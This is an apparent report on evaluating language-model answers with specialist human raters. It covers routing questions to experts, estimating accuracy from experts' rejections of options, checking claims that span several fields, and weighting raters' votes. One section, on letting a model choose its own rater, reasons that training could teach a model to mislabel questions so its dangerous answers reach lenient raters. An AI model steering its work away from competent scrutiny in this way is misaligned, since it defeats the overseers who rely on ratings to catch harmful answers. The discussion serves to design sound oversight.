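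To use these methods, the developer must estimate how likely each rater is to err on each kind of question. In these papers, researchers compare the experts' answers with known labels. In a rater pool, the expert instead judges a model's answer, and the developer compares that verdict with a reference verdict, which usually has to come from another specialist.

The data needed to test every rater in every field grows quickly. With 1,000 raters and 100 fields, 30 test items per combination would mean 3 million ratings, or 750,000 hours at 15 minutes each. At a super rater's starting wage of $21 an hour, that would cost nearly $16 million. Even then, a rater who got 27 of the 30 right in a field could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Testing each rater only in the field they claim would cost about $160,000, but wouldn't show who else could cover that field when they were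 busy.

### Working with less data and a changing pool

Standard training makes this worse because it requires an answer from every expert on every training example. The algorithm in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) consults at most one expert per example. It keeps a set of candidate routers that fit the results so far. For each example, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to consult them if the remaining routers differ on how that expert should score, since the result would help eliminate some of those routers.

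Consulting experts unevenly would distort the results, so the algorithm gives more weight to verdicts that it had little chance of collecting. If it picks one of three experts at random and consults that expert half the time, the chance of getting that particular verdict is one in six, so the verdict counts six times. In experiments, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. However, it needs the correct label for every training example in advance. Its guarantee on the number of queries needed also assumes that at least one expert is right each time, which fails in a field that nobody in the pool knows well.

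A router can also do well on average while sending nothing to its rarest specialists. Suppose 95% of questions are general and 5% are about an unusual disease. A generalist is right on 90% of the general questions and 60% of the disease questions, while a specialist would be right on 90% of the disease questions. Sending everything to the generalist gives 88.5% accuracy overall, and perfect routing gives 90%. That 1.5-point difference is easy to miss in training, but it means that 40% of verdicts on disease questions are wrong instead of 10%.

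Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, found that existing methods tend to favour the expert who is best on most inputs, and so do barely better than sending that expert everything. Their method requires the router to score the right expert above the others by a clear margin, which is set separately for each expert. It did better than the existing approach on image classification and on routing exam questions between language models. In the language-model test, the benefit came from using small, cheap models when they were good enough, instead of overusing an expensive generalist. All of the experts were models, so the tests don't show whether the method would send more cases to a neglected human specialist, though the mathematics is the same.

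Human pools also change constantly, as Katya found when her project disappeared after two days. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for pools where experts come and go and their reliability drifts, for example as clinicians tire during a shift. The system gets feedback only on the expert it chose, so it occasionally picks at random from whoever is available to avoid settling on one expert too early.

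Dang and colleagues measure success by regret, the gap between the system's total cost and that of the best fixed routing rule in hindsight. Under their assumptions, the bound on regret over T decisions grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so the bound on average regret per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3). Reducing that average bound tenfold means going from a thousand decisions to a million, which is slow for a rare field that gets ten questions a week.

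If every difficult heart question goes to the same cardiologist, the last question may wait for days. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) consider a system that either accepts a language model's answer or defers to experts with limited time. It should defer when the expected cost of a wrong answer is greater than the cost of review, including the delay to later questions. If a wrong answer costs $20 and review costs $4 with an empty queue, the system should defer whenever the model is less than 80% likely to be right. If a long queue raises the cost of review to $10, the threshold falls to 50%.

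Deferring to experts less often gives the system less evidence about the model's reliability, because it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert checks it. If it overestimates the model's reliability early on, it stops sending questions to experts and can't correct the error. The researchers' algorithm therefore treats the model as about as unreliable as the evidence allows, which leads to more checking at the start. However, the researchers assume that experts are always right, and their system decides whether to defer without seeing the question. It can't distinguish a heart question from a tax question, so a developer would still need a way to choose between specialists.

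### How much do routing errors cost?

A developer could avoid much of this record-keeping by having a language model read each question and name the field. Medicine offers a partial test. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 real emergency cases. The records did not include the specialists each patient needed, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a specialty for each diagnosis. Four clinicians then checked its choices on 400 of the cases, with two reading each case.

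On average, they judged 81.5% of the choices correct and another 15.5% acceptable, for example because the model had named a generalist or a related specialty.

One clinician judged 94% of the choices correct, and another judged 69% correct. Of two who read the same cases, one found no outright errors and the other found them in about 9% of choices. Some of the 18.5% of choices not judged correct may therefore reflect differences of opinion about who should see a patient.

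The model's task was also easier because it already had the diagnosis. In a separate test, it was given only the patient's symptoms and basic details, and allowed to name three specialties. At least one was on the reference list in 88% of cases. But the same model had written that list, so the figure partly measures how consistent the model is with its own answers.

Questions to a chatbot can resemble either task. The field is clear from a question like "What is the maximum dose of this heart drug?" In the earlier case of a patient whose depression might have come from the blood-pressure drug moxonidine, a psychiatrist would be the obvious choice, but someone who knows blood-pressure drugs might be most likely to spot the problem.

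To see what routing errors do to the ratings, suppose raters are right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% outside it. If routing is right 81.5% of the time, their overall accuracy is

0.815 × 0.90 + 0.185 × 0.60 = 0.8445

or about 84%. Every ten points of routing accuracy are worth three points of rating accuracy. The strictest clinician's figure for correct choices would give 81% and the most generous one's 88%. With purely random routing among a hundred fields, accuracy would be just over 60%, so even a mediocre router captures most of the benefit of having specialists.

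The 84% figure counts every routing error as equally bad, which is probably too harsh. If the 15.5% of choices that were acceptable lead to raters in a related specialty, and those raters are right 80% of the time, the overall figure rises to about 88%. But raters working close to their own field may be the most likely to apply a familiar rule where it doesn't hold.

The average is also misleading if misrouted questions are concentrated in particular fields. If a router sends every question about one rare disease to the wrong department, ratings on that disease will be 60% accurate however well the rest of the system works. A developer should therefore check routing field by field.

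### Letting a model choose its own rater

The easiest router to build is the model that answers the questions, which could also label each answer with a field such as "cardiology". It already has the question as input and covers more fields than any human dispatcher. This is risky if the model's reward depends on which rater receives the answer.

In the heart-drug example, out-of-field raters score the dangerous answer much higher than cardiologists do. Suppose the model sometimes labels such questions "heart medicine" and sometimes "general health", and the second label sends them to generalists. Dangerous answers will then earn more reward when the question is labeled "general health". If training adjusts the labels along with the answers, it will make dangerous answers with that label more common. This can happen without the model intending to escape scrutiny, just as a model can learn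 that raters like long answers without intending anything.

This argument is based on how training works, not on an observed case. The closest evidence is about AI models that score answers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google's guidance that such judges may give higher scores to related models and can miss unsafe outputs. This bias differs from a router choosing a lenient rater, but a router from the same family as the model could make the same mistakes and miss that a question about depression also involves blood-pressure drugs.

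Developers can remove the direct incentive by using a separate router and never rewarding it for high ratings. They can also choose the rater from the question alone, so that the model's wording can't influence the choice. But then the router can't react if the answer strays into another field. An answer to a question about back pain might recommend a drug that is dangerous for people with kidney disease, and the router wouldn't have sent it to a kidney specialist.

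Random checks would cover some of that gap. If a developer sends 200 answers a week to a second rater chosen without the model's involvement, it can compare the two sets of verdicts. Suppose the model's chosen raters approve 90% of those answers and the independently chosen raters approve 80%. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large across 200 answers. But the second rater might just be stricter, so the developer would then need a specialist to read the answers on which the two raters disagreed.

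## What can be done when no single specialist can judge the whole answer?

Sending an answer to the right specialist works only if one person knows enough to judge it. Chest pain can come from the heart, the lungs, the gullet or the muscles between the ribs. A cardiologist can often rule the heart in or out but may not know which of the other three is the cause. A treatment plan for someone with depression, arthritis and kidney disease is even harder to judge, because it contains advice from several fields.

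If a question has a fixed list of possible answers, the developer can ask each specialist only about the option they know. If the answer is a longer text, the developer can split it into claims and send each claim to a different specialist.

### Asking each specialist about one option

Yin and colleagues worked out how to measure a model's accuracy when specialists can usually only rule answers out. Their method uses multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in their field.

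If a lung specialist says the chest-pain case isn't a lung problem, that reply is a complementary label, which rules out one option and leaves three open. If the specialist says it is a lung problem, the developer has an ordinary label, which identifies the right option. Either way, the specialist doesn't have to choose among all four.

The specialists also judge the case without seeing the model's answer, so confident wording can't sway them.

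### From rejections to an accuracy figure

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and on every question a specialist has rejected one of the three wrong options at random. Only a wrong answer can match the rejected option, and each wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of doing so. The model therefore makes about three times as many mistakes as the rejections reveal. If it chose the rejected option 100 times, it got about 300 questions wrong, and its accuracy is about 70%.

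In general, let K be the number of options, A the model's accuracy, and q the share of rejected options that the model avoided. Then

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With K = 4 and q = 0.9, this is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples would equal the true accuracy. Using q itself would badly overstate the accuracy, since a model that got every question wrong would still avoid two thirds of the rejected options.

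The price is precision, because multiplying by K − 1 also magnifies chance variation. With n labels, the variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n for complementary labels and A(1 − A)/n for ordinary ones. Dividing one by the other shows how many complementary labels it takes to match one ordinary label:

1 + (K − 2)/A

With four options and a model that is 70% accurate, it takes about 3.9 rejections to match the precision of one ordinary label. A developer with 300 ordinary labels would know the model's accuracy to within a standard error of 2.6 points, and would need nearly 1,160 rejections to know it as precisely. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 71 rejections to match one ordinary label.

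The method also doesn't find most of the mistakes, even though it measures accuracy over a whole set of questions. In the example, the rejections identify 100 wrong answers, but the other 200 look the same as correct ones.

### Combining yeses and noes

Random assignment produces both kinds of label, because one of the K specialists is responsible for the right option. A thousand four-option questions should yield about 250 yeses and 750 noes. Each set gives its own estimate of accuracy, and Yin and colleagues average the two, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. At 70% accuracy, the weight on the yeses is

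(2.7 × 250) / (2.7 × 250 + 0.7 × 750) = 0.56

If estimated accuracy is 74% from the yes replies and 66% from the no replies, the combined estimate is 70.5%. Together, the 1,000 replies provide about as much information as 444 ordinary labels.

The best weight depends on the accuracy the developer is trying to find, so the developer calculates the weight from a preliminary estimate of that accuracy. Yin and colleagues also tried maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracy that makes both sets of replies most probable, and got nearly identical results.

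### What the experiments found

The model's accuracy on the full set of ten-option exam questions from MMLU-Pro was 78.0%. Estimates from 300 ordinary labels averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points over three runs. Estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0%, but their standard deviation was 12.5 points. In three of five tests on standard exams, the combined estimate was closer to the full-set accuracy than the estimate from ordinary labels alone.

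Yin and colleagues then chose two tasks that resemble a division of labour between specialists. In one, a model sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. In the other, it sorted Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries. The table gives the estimated accuracy in per cent, with the typical standard deviation within a run.

| Task | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
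| Medical abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |
| 496 company reports | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| 3,269 company reports | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |

The method worked well on the medical abstracts. On the smaller set of company reports, the complementary labels were almost useless alone because the uncertainty was larger than the estimate. Adding them to the ordinary labels reduced the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 6.5 points, even though there were 15 times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones.

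The researchers also used complementary labels to improve AI systems. ADAS and AFlow are programs that have a language model write many workflows, score them, and build on the best. ADAS found one workflow that lists the main medical principles in an abstract, then uses the list to classify the abstract. With scores based on complementary labels, both programs found workflows that beat hand-designed ones on graduate-level science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts.

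These results are less precise than they look. The researchers scored workflows both by q and by the accuracy calculated from it, and reported whichever version did better. With ADAS, using q led to 61.6% on the medical abstracts and 47.2% on the science questions, while using the calculated accuracy led to 67.8% and 42.4%. But both versions would pick the same workflow from the same candidates, because converting q into accuracy doesn't change which one ranks highest. The gaps must come from how the programs used the scores during the search, or from chance. Beating the hand-designed workflows also doesn't show how much a developer loses by searching with rejections instead of full labels, because those workflows involved no search.

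### When specialists make mistakes

No specialists took part in any of these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from answer keys, so every simulated cardiologist recognised heart disease perfectly. The experiments support the mathematics, but they don't show whether real specialists would supply good enough labels.

Suppose that specialists wrongly reject their own option 10% of the time when it is right, and otherwise make no mistakes. Out of 1,000 four-option questions, the chosen specialist is responsible for the right option in 250 and wrongly rejects it in 25. The developer then has 775 rejections, of which 750 are valid and 25 are false. A model with 70% accuracy chooses the rejected option in 75 of the valid cases. If the specialists' mistakes are independent of the model's, it also chooses the rejected option in 70% of the false cases, or 17.5, because the rejected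 option is correct there. The total of 92.5 clashes is 11.9% of the 775 rejections. Multiplying by three gives an estimated error rate of 36%, so the estimated accuracy falls from 70% to about 64%.

The estimate can also be too high, because specialists and models may well struggle with the same unusual cases. If all 25 false rejections fell on questions that the model also got wrong, there would be no extra clashes, and the estimate from the noes would be 71%. The estimate from the yeses would be further off. The specialists would have confirmed the right option in 225 cases, and the model would have been right in 175 of them, or 78%. Combining the two estimates gives about 75%, which overstates the model's accuracy because the specialists made their mistakes on questions it also got wrong.

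Developers can partly check for this. Since they choose the specialist at random, a quarter of the replies to four-option questions should be yes, whichever diseases are most common. In this example only 22.5% are. Chance could explain that shortfall in 1,000 replies but almost certainly not in 10,000. But the check doesn't reveal which questions the specialists got wrong, and it fails if they also wrongly claim enough cases from other fields to make up the difference.

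In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) collected complementary labels from real people, though not from specialists. They showed crowd workers an image with four possible labels and asked them to pick any label that was wrong. On images from ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, 3.9% of the labels they picked were correct. The correct label was among the four only 40% of the time, so workers made this mistake in about one in ten of the cases where they could have.

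Even a 3.9% error rate could make the accuracy estimate much too low, because with ten options the formula would multiply the effect of the errors by nine. If 3.9% of all rejections were false, independently of the model's mistakes, the formula would give an estimate of 46% for a model whose true accuracy is 70%.

Wang and colleagues used their labels to train image classifiers, and the errors did a lot of harm there too. One standard method reached 64% accuracy with simulated labels and 35% with the workers' labels. The researchers had planned to use 100 classes, but gave up because existing methods failed with that many even when the simulated labels were perfect. The workers earned three cents for every ten images, so better-paid specialists might be more careful, but they would also face much harder questions.

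The workers also picked "airplane" and "automobile" unusually often, although *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) suggests that human choices were somewhat more evenly spread than those of AI annotators. Choosing the specialist at random prevents this bias, but only if the chosen specialist always has to answer. If specialists could skip hard cases and reject only absurd options, a model that never chose an absurd option would appear to be 100% accurate. For the same reason, the developer can't send each question to the specialist most likely to know the answer, which would normally be sensible.

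### Overlapping fields and open-ended answers

The formula also assumes that exactly one option is right, but sometimes more than one is. An overactive thyroid can disturb the heart's rhythm, for example, so a cardiologist and a hormone specialist might both claim the same patient. If two of four options are right, a random rejection has only two wrong options to fall on, so it matches a wrong answer half the time instead of a third of the time. The formula then gives an error rate of 45% when the true rate is 30%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that fields can overlap and point to methods for handling biased, noisy or multiple complementary labels, but they did not test these methods in their framework.

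A specialist's yes also confirms only what the developer asked. When the options are fields of medicine, a cardiologist's yes confirms that the patient has a heart problem, but the model's answer could still recommend the wrong drug.

Some open-ended problems can be turned into multiple-choice ones. Yin and colleagues give the example of a software fault with an unknown cause, where the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault started in theirs. This works because the possible sources of the fault can be listed. A page of advice on living with heart failure has no comparable list, and the researchers accept that complementary labels may not make sense for answers like that.

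### Splitting an answer into claims

A developer can split a long answer into claims, send each claim to someone who knows the subject, and combine the verdicts. In the earlier example, where a heart patient asks about a drug, a supplement and a tax deduction, a cardiologist, a pharmacist and a tax lawyer could each judge one part. Unlike the multiple-choice method, this can show where the answer is wrong.

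Automated fact-checkers already work much the same way. They usually break a text into short claims, look for evidence on each one, and report how many the evidence supports. This works well for claims that can be checked exactly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, a program that checks financial claims against filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92.

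For text in general, the survey describes the evidence on splitting as mixed. Splitting can make checking more accurate, but it also introduces errors, and the survey found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. For example, a careless split of "If you start this blood thinner, stop taking aspirin" produces the claim "Stop taking aspirin". A cardiologist might rightly call that claim dangerous for many heart patients, but the model never made it.

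Splitting an answer into parts can also hide mistakes. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found that chatbots sometimes merged facts about different people or things into one paragraph. If two doctors share a name, a biography could give one doctor's degree and the other's prize. A checker who looked up each claim separately would find support for both.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) deliberately created such mistakes by having a model reorder the events in summaries of books and television episodes, then rewrite the text to read smoothly. In one example, a man is violent before a break-up, and the woman later goes out with someone else. In the reordered version, her going out with someone else seems to provoke the violence, though each event happened.

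When an AI model checked a summary's claims one at a time, it scored true summaries above ones with the events reordered only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The same model did somewhat better when it judged the whole text (64%). Newer models would probably improve on the 64%, but a better model can't fix the claim-by-claim method, because the separate claims don't include the order of events. A human specialist who received only one claim would have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues got better results by checking the order of events as well as the facts.

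A list of claims leaves out their order, and *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that it also can't express how facts belong together or whether an open-ended answer covers enough ground. If three specialists each check only their own part of an answer, none of them checks whether it needed a fourth part.

### Errors at the joins

An error at a join is a mistake in how the parts of an answer fit together, when each part would be fine alone. Suppose a model recommends an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, for a patient's depression and an anti-inflammatory painkiller for their arthritis. A psychiatrist could reasonably approve the SSRI and an arthritis specialist the painkiller, but taking both increases the risk of bleeding.

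Many drug combinations carry risks like this. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, examined 12 UK clinical guidelines, each written for a single condition. A family doctor and two pharmacists looked up the recommended drugs in the standard British reference book. They counted the potentially serious interactions involving drugs for three of the conditions:

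| Guideline | Potentially serious drug interactions | What the guideline mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 133 | Two interactions |
| Heart failure | 111 | None |
| Depression | 89 | Only SSRIs with anti-inflammatory painkillers or aspirin |

The counts cover pairs of drugs, not patients, and "potentially serious" describes how bad the harm could be, not how likely it is. Doctors are also expected to use their own judgement when applying the guidelines, so the counts don't show how often a specialist would miss an interaction. But they show how easily sound advice on separate conditions can add up to a harmful plan.

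The number of joins grows faster than the number of parts. A patient with five conditions and two drugs for each takes ten drugs, which form 45 pairs. Only five of those pairs consist of two drugs for the same condition. The other 40 combine drugs for different conditions, which different specialists may treat. Patients with several conditions are common. *Adverse Drug Reactions and Drug Interactions in Multimorbid Patients* cites estimates that as many as 65% to 98% of people aged 65 or over in rich countries have at least two chronic diseases.

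A join can also lie between a recommendation and a fact about the patient. Dumbreck and colleagues found 32 potentially serious conflicts between the recommended diabetes drugs and other diseases, 27 of which involved chronic kidney disease. A diabetes specialist who received only the sentence recommending the drug wouldn't know that the patient had kidney disease.

A program can look up all 45 pairs of drugs in a database, but few other fields have a comparable one. Suppose a financial adviser tells an American retiree to withdraw $40,000 from a pension account for a new roof, and an insurance adviser says the retiree's income is low enough for subsidised health cover. Both could be right about their own part, but the withdrawal may count as income and end the subsidy, a connection someone has to think of before anyone can check it.

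### How do journals review work that crosses fields?

Journals and funding bodies have long had to evaluate work that no single reviewer fully understands. *beyond blind faith*, which draws on 81 interviews with members of 12 American funding panels, notes that it is hard to find reviewers with expertise in every part of an interdisciplinary proposal. One participant in *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a study of interdisciplinary work in software engineering, suggested that some reviewers could judge only the parts they know.

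When a paper spans several fields, some peer reviewers tell editors which parts they feel confident about, or ask colleagues for help, sometimes without telling the journal. Reviewers described these informal practices in *Possibilities for the peer review of interdisciplinary research* (Vesma, 2026), which surveyed 164 researchers at a British university and interviewed 12. None of the ten reviewers interviewed had received formal guidance on evaluating interdisciplinary work, and none reported being able to discuss a paper with its other reviewers.

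Knowing where a reviewer's expertise ends helps little if nobody acts on it. One of Vesma's interviewees included colleagues' comments in a review and suggested that the editor ask one of those colleagues for a second opinion. The editor only forwarded the comments to the paper's authors, and the journal published the paper although the reviewer still had doubts. An editor at another journal said that it typically takes 15 or 20 invitations to find two reviewers, which leaves little room to match them closely to the parts of a paper.

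A varied group of reviewers seems to cover more of the work. Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing*, analysed reviews of 4,991 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. When a paper's reviewers worked on different topics, their reviews together discussed more of the paper and repeated each other less. The researchers tried to account for other differences, such as how well the reviewers knew the subject, but did not assign reviewers at random. They also measured what the reviews discussed, not whether reviewers found errors.

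Even within one field, a single reviewer may not be enough. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists examine individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two human reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 3.1% on one measure, and on another, a second reviewer recovered 25.8% of the first one's points. Different expertise explains some of the low overlap, but it still suggests that giving each claim to just one specialist would miss a good deal.

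Peer review can miss errors within a single discipline as well as conflicts between disciplines. Times Higher Education's *Too complex for the jury?* describes a flawed multidisciplinary paper in *Science* on the "reactome". According to one critic, an organic chemist would easily have spotted the mistakes. The journal's executive editor accepted that even a diverse group of reviewers can miss what is obvious to a specialist. The problem seems to have been a missing specialist rather than a conflict between parts that were each correct.

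Journals also have to turn partial reviews into one decision. *Good practice in interdisciplinary peer review* (Lyall and King, 2013) quotes a complaint that funding bodies look for one weakness in a single discipline instead of the strength of the combination. A developer who let any specialist veto an answer would have the same problem. If five specialists each wrongly object to 10% of sound answers, independently of one another, together they will veto about 41% of sound answers.

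Peer reviewers' penalty for crossing fields seems to be small. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) studied 128,950 manuscripts submitted to a large science publisher. Papers whose mix of topics was one standard deviation broader than average were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted. Papers with a similar increase in the variety of their references were 0.9 points more likely to be accepted, though neither figure measures whether the reviewers judged the papers correctly.

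Specialists asked to score the whole answer must again judge material outside their field. In *Applicants as reviewers*, people from other disciplines gave funding proposals slightly higher scores than people from the same discipline did. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) also describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers judged proposals close to their own work more harshly. Recording each specialist's verdict on their own part separately would be safer.

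### Who checks the joins?

None of these peer-review studies counted errors that arise where one specialist's part meets another's, so there is little direct evidence on how to catch them. A sensible start is to show every specialist the whole answer and mark the part they are responsible for, so that the psychiatrist at least sees the painkiller, even if it falls outside their part.

The developer could also ask specialists what their approval depends on. A cardiologist might approve a blood-pressure drug only if the patient isn't taking a particular type of diuretic. A careful reader with no medical training, or a program, could then search the rest of the answer for that type of diuretic. This makes some of the connections between different specialists' parts simple to check, but specialists can list only the conditions they think of.

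When specialists each judge part of an answer, someone also needs to be responsible for judging how the parts fit together. In medicine, that could be a pharmacist or a family doctor, who may know less about each disease than the specialists but more about how treatments interact. An evaluator pool made up only of narrow specialists might have nobody suited to this job.

Developers could test which way of reviewing answers works best by planting errors that arise only when parts of an answer are combined, such as two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. They could give some answers to specialists who see only their own parts, some to specialists who see the whole answer and each other's comments, and some to a generalist with reference books. Each group should also receive answers without such errors, so that developers can count false alarms.

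## When some raters know more than others, how should their votes be combined?

A developer who collects several ratings of the same answer has to combine them into one verdict. The simplest way is a majority vote, which works badly when most raters lack the knowledge to judge the answer. Several other methods are designed to give more weight to the raters who know more. They suit questions with a right answer, such as whether a dose is safe, rather than disputes between equally qualified specialists.

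### When is a majority right?

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote on a yes-or-no question if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability of a right verdict approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 people is right 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people is right 98% of the time.

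The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among 11 is right 25% of the time, and among 101 it is right 2% of the time.

Out-of-field raters can break both conditions. Blind guessing would be right half the time, but in the earlier heart-drug example, people who missed the dangerous dose chose the correct answer only 30% of the time because the wrong one was more polished. They also tend to make the same mistakes, since the same polish misleads all of them.

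Suppose a cardiologist is right 90% of the time about which of two answers is correct, and four outsiders are each right 40% of the time. For now, assume that they all err independently. The majority can be right in two ways:

- The cardiologist is right and at least two outsiders agree: 0.9 × 0.525 = 0.472.
- The cardiologist is wrong but at least three outsiders are right: 0.1 × 0.179 = 0.018.

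The majority is therefore right 49% of the time, and the developer would do far better to ask only the cardiologist.

Now suppose that half the questions have a tempting wrong answer. The outsiders are right 10% of the time on those questions and 70% of the time on the rest, so they still average 40%. The majority's overall accuracy barely changes, at 47%, but it is 5% on the questions with a tempting wrong answer and 89% on the rest. Adding more outsiders would push the 5% towards zero.

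### Weighting votes by reliability

If the developer knows how reliable each rater is, it can give some votes more weight. Suppose a rater is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct. Their vote for answer A then multiplies the odds that A is correct by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply the odds one after another, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should have the weight

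w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The cardiologist's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and each outsider's is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The negative weight means an outsider's vote for A is slight evidence against A. Even if all four outsiders vote the same way, their weights add up to −1.62, which is smaller in magnitude than the cardiologist's 2.20, so the cardiologist always decides the result and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time.

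When raters choose among K options, each vote can be weighted by ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater is right. The weight is zero for someone who guesses at random. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that no other rule for combining the votes does better on average, provided that the raters err independently and the options appear in random order. If everyone is equally reliable, this rule is the same as an ordinary majority vote.

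On GPQA, the hard science exam with four options per question, people from other fields scored 34% and specialists 65%. This formula gives an outsider's vote a weight of 0.44 and a specialist's 1.72, so four outsiders who agreed would just outweigh one specialist. That would be reasonable if they had reached the same answer independently, but not if a question writer had planted a wrong option that appeals to people who half-know the subject.

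A variation on the heart example shows how much independence matters. Suppose six outsiders are each right 60% of the time, while the cardiologist is still right 90% of the time. The outsiders' combined weight is 2.43, so they overrule the cardiologist when they are unanimous. If they err independently, this rarely happens, and the weighted vote is right 90.1% of the time. If all six rely on the same web page, they are always unanimous, and the weighted vote is right only 60% of the time. Adding the outsiders raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 30 points in the second, even though the developer knows everyone's exact accuracy in both.

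*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which a calculation uses the correct accuracies of three raters but reaches the wrong verdict with near-certainty, because it ignores the links between their votes. The paper also proves that, even when every rater is better than chance, a rule that assumes independence can keep getting a fixed share of questions wrong however many raters vote.

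The best rule in that proof makes almost no mistakes with a large enough group, because it also uses how strongly people agree. The votes cluster when the true label is "yes" and scatter when it is "no", so a nearly unanimous "no" shows that the right answer is "yes". A developer could use such a pattern only after learning it from past cases.

### Estimating reliability without reference answers

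Developers often don't know how reliable their raters are, but they can learn something from how often the raters agree. Two independent raters with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong. On a question with two options, their agreement rate is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose a cardiologist agrees with each of two family doctors on 66% of comparisons, while the family doctors agree with each other on 58%. The left-hand side is then 0.32 for each pair that includes the cardiologist and 0.16 for the two family doctors. Multiplying the two 0.32s and dividing by 0.16 cancels the family doctors' accuracies and leaves (2p − 1)² = 0.64 for the cardiologist. The cardiologist's accuracy is therefore 90%, and each family doctor's is 70%. In one of their methods, Ai and colleagues use the same relationship to choose the accuracies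 that best reproduce the observed agreement rates.

The classic method is older and handles more kinds of error. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. It describes each rater with a table of how often they return each verdict for each possible truth, so it can distinguish a rater who misses many errors but rarely raises a false alarm from one who does the opposite.

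The method works like this:

1. Make a first guess at the truth about every answer, usually by majority vote.
2. Treating that guess as correct, work out each rater's table, and how common each truth is.
3. Use the tables to calculate a new probability for each possible truth about each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of a possible truth t is proportional to

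(how common t is) × (the chance of rater 1's verdict if t is true) × (the chance of rater 2's verdict if t is true) × …

Suppose the current estimates are that 20% of answers contain an error, that a cardiologist catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, and that two outsiders each catch 30% and wrongly flag 10%. The cardiologist flags an answer and both outsiders approve it. The two products are

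error: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.088
no error: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.032

so the answer has a 73% chance of containing an error, although the majority approved it. When step 2 comes round again, the answer counts as 0.73 of a faulty answer and 0.27 of a sound one. The cardiologist gets credit for 0.73 of a catch, and each outsider is charged with 0.73 of a miss.

Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best. It also needs plenty of data, because with a five-point scale, each rater's table contains 20 separate numbers to estimate. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 227 people who had compared model answers, and found that the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had made very few comparisons. A specialist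 in a rare disease could also get a low score because they had rated few answers.

### Reliability that depends on the question

Dawid and Skene's method gives each person one table for all questions. If a cardiologist is right on 90% of heart questions and 50% of tax questions, and rates equal numbers of each, the table shows an accuracy of 70%. The cardiologist's vote then has a weight of 0.85 on every question, when it should be 2.20 on heart questions and zero on tax questions.

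*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains one extension, GLAD, which gives each rater an ability score and each item a difficulty score. This helps when some questions are harder for everyone. But a question about the heart is hard for a tax lawyer and easy for a cardiologist, so a single difficulty score can't describe it.

In *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) represent each image in a labelling task by several characteristics, and each annotator by their competence, expertise and bias. Their model can find groups of annotators with different knowledge, and groups of images that differ in kind, without anyone defining the groups beforehand.

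A simpler version uses features that the developer already has, such as the field of the question. Rater j's accuracy on a question with features x could be

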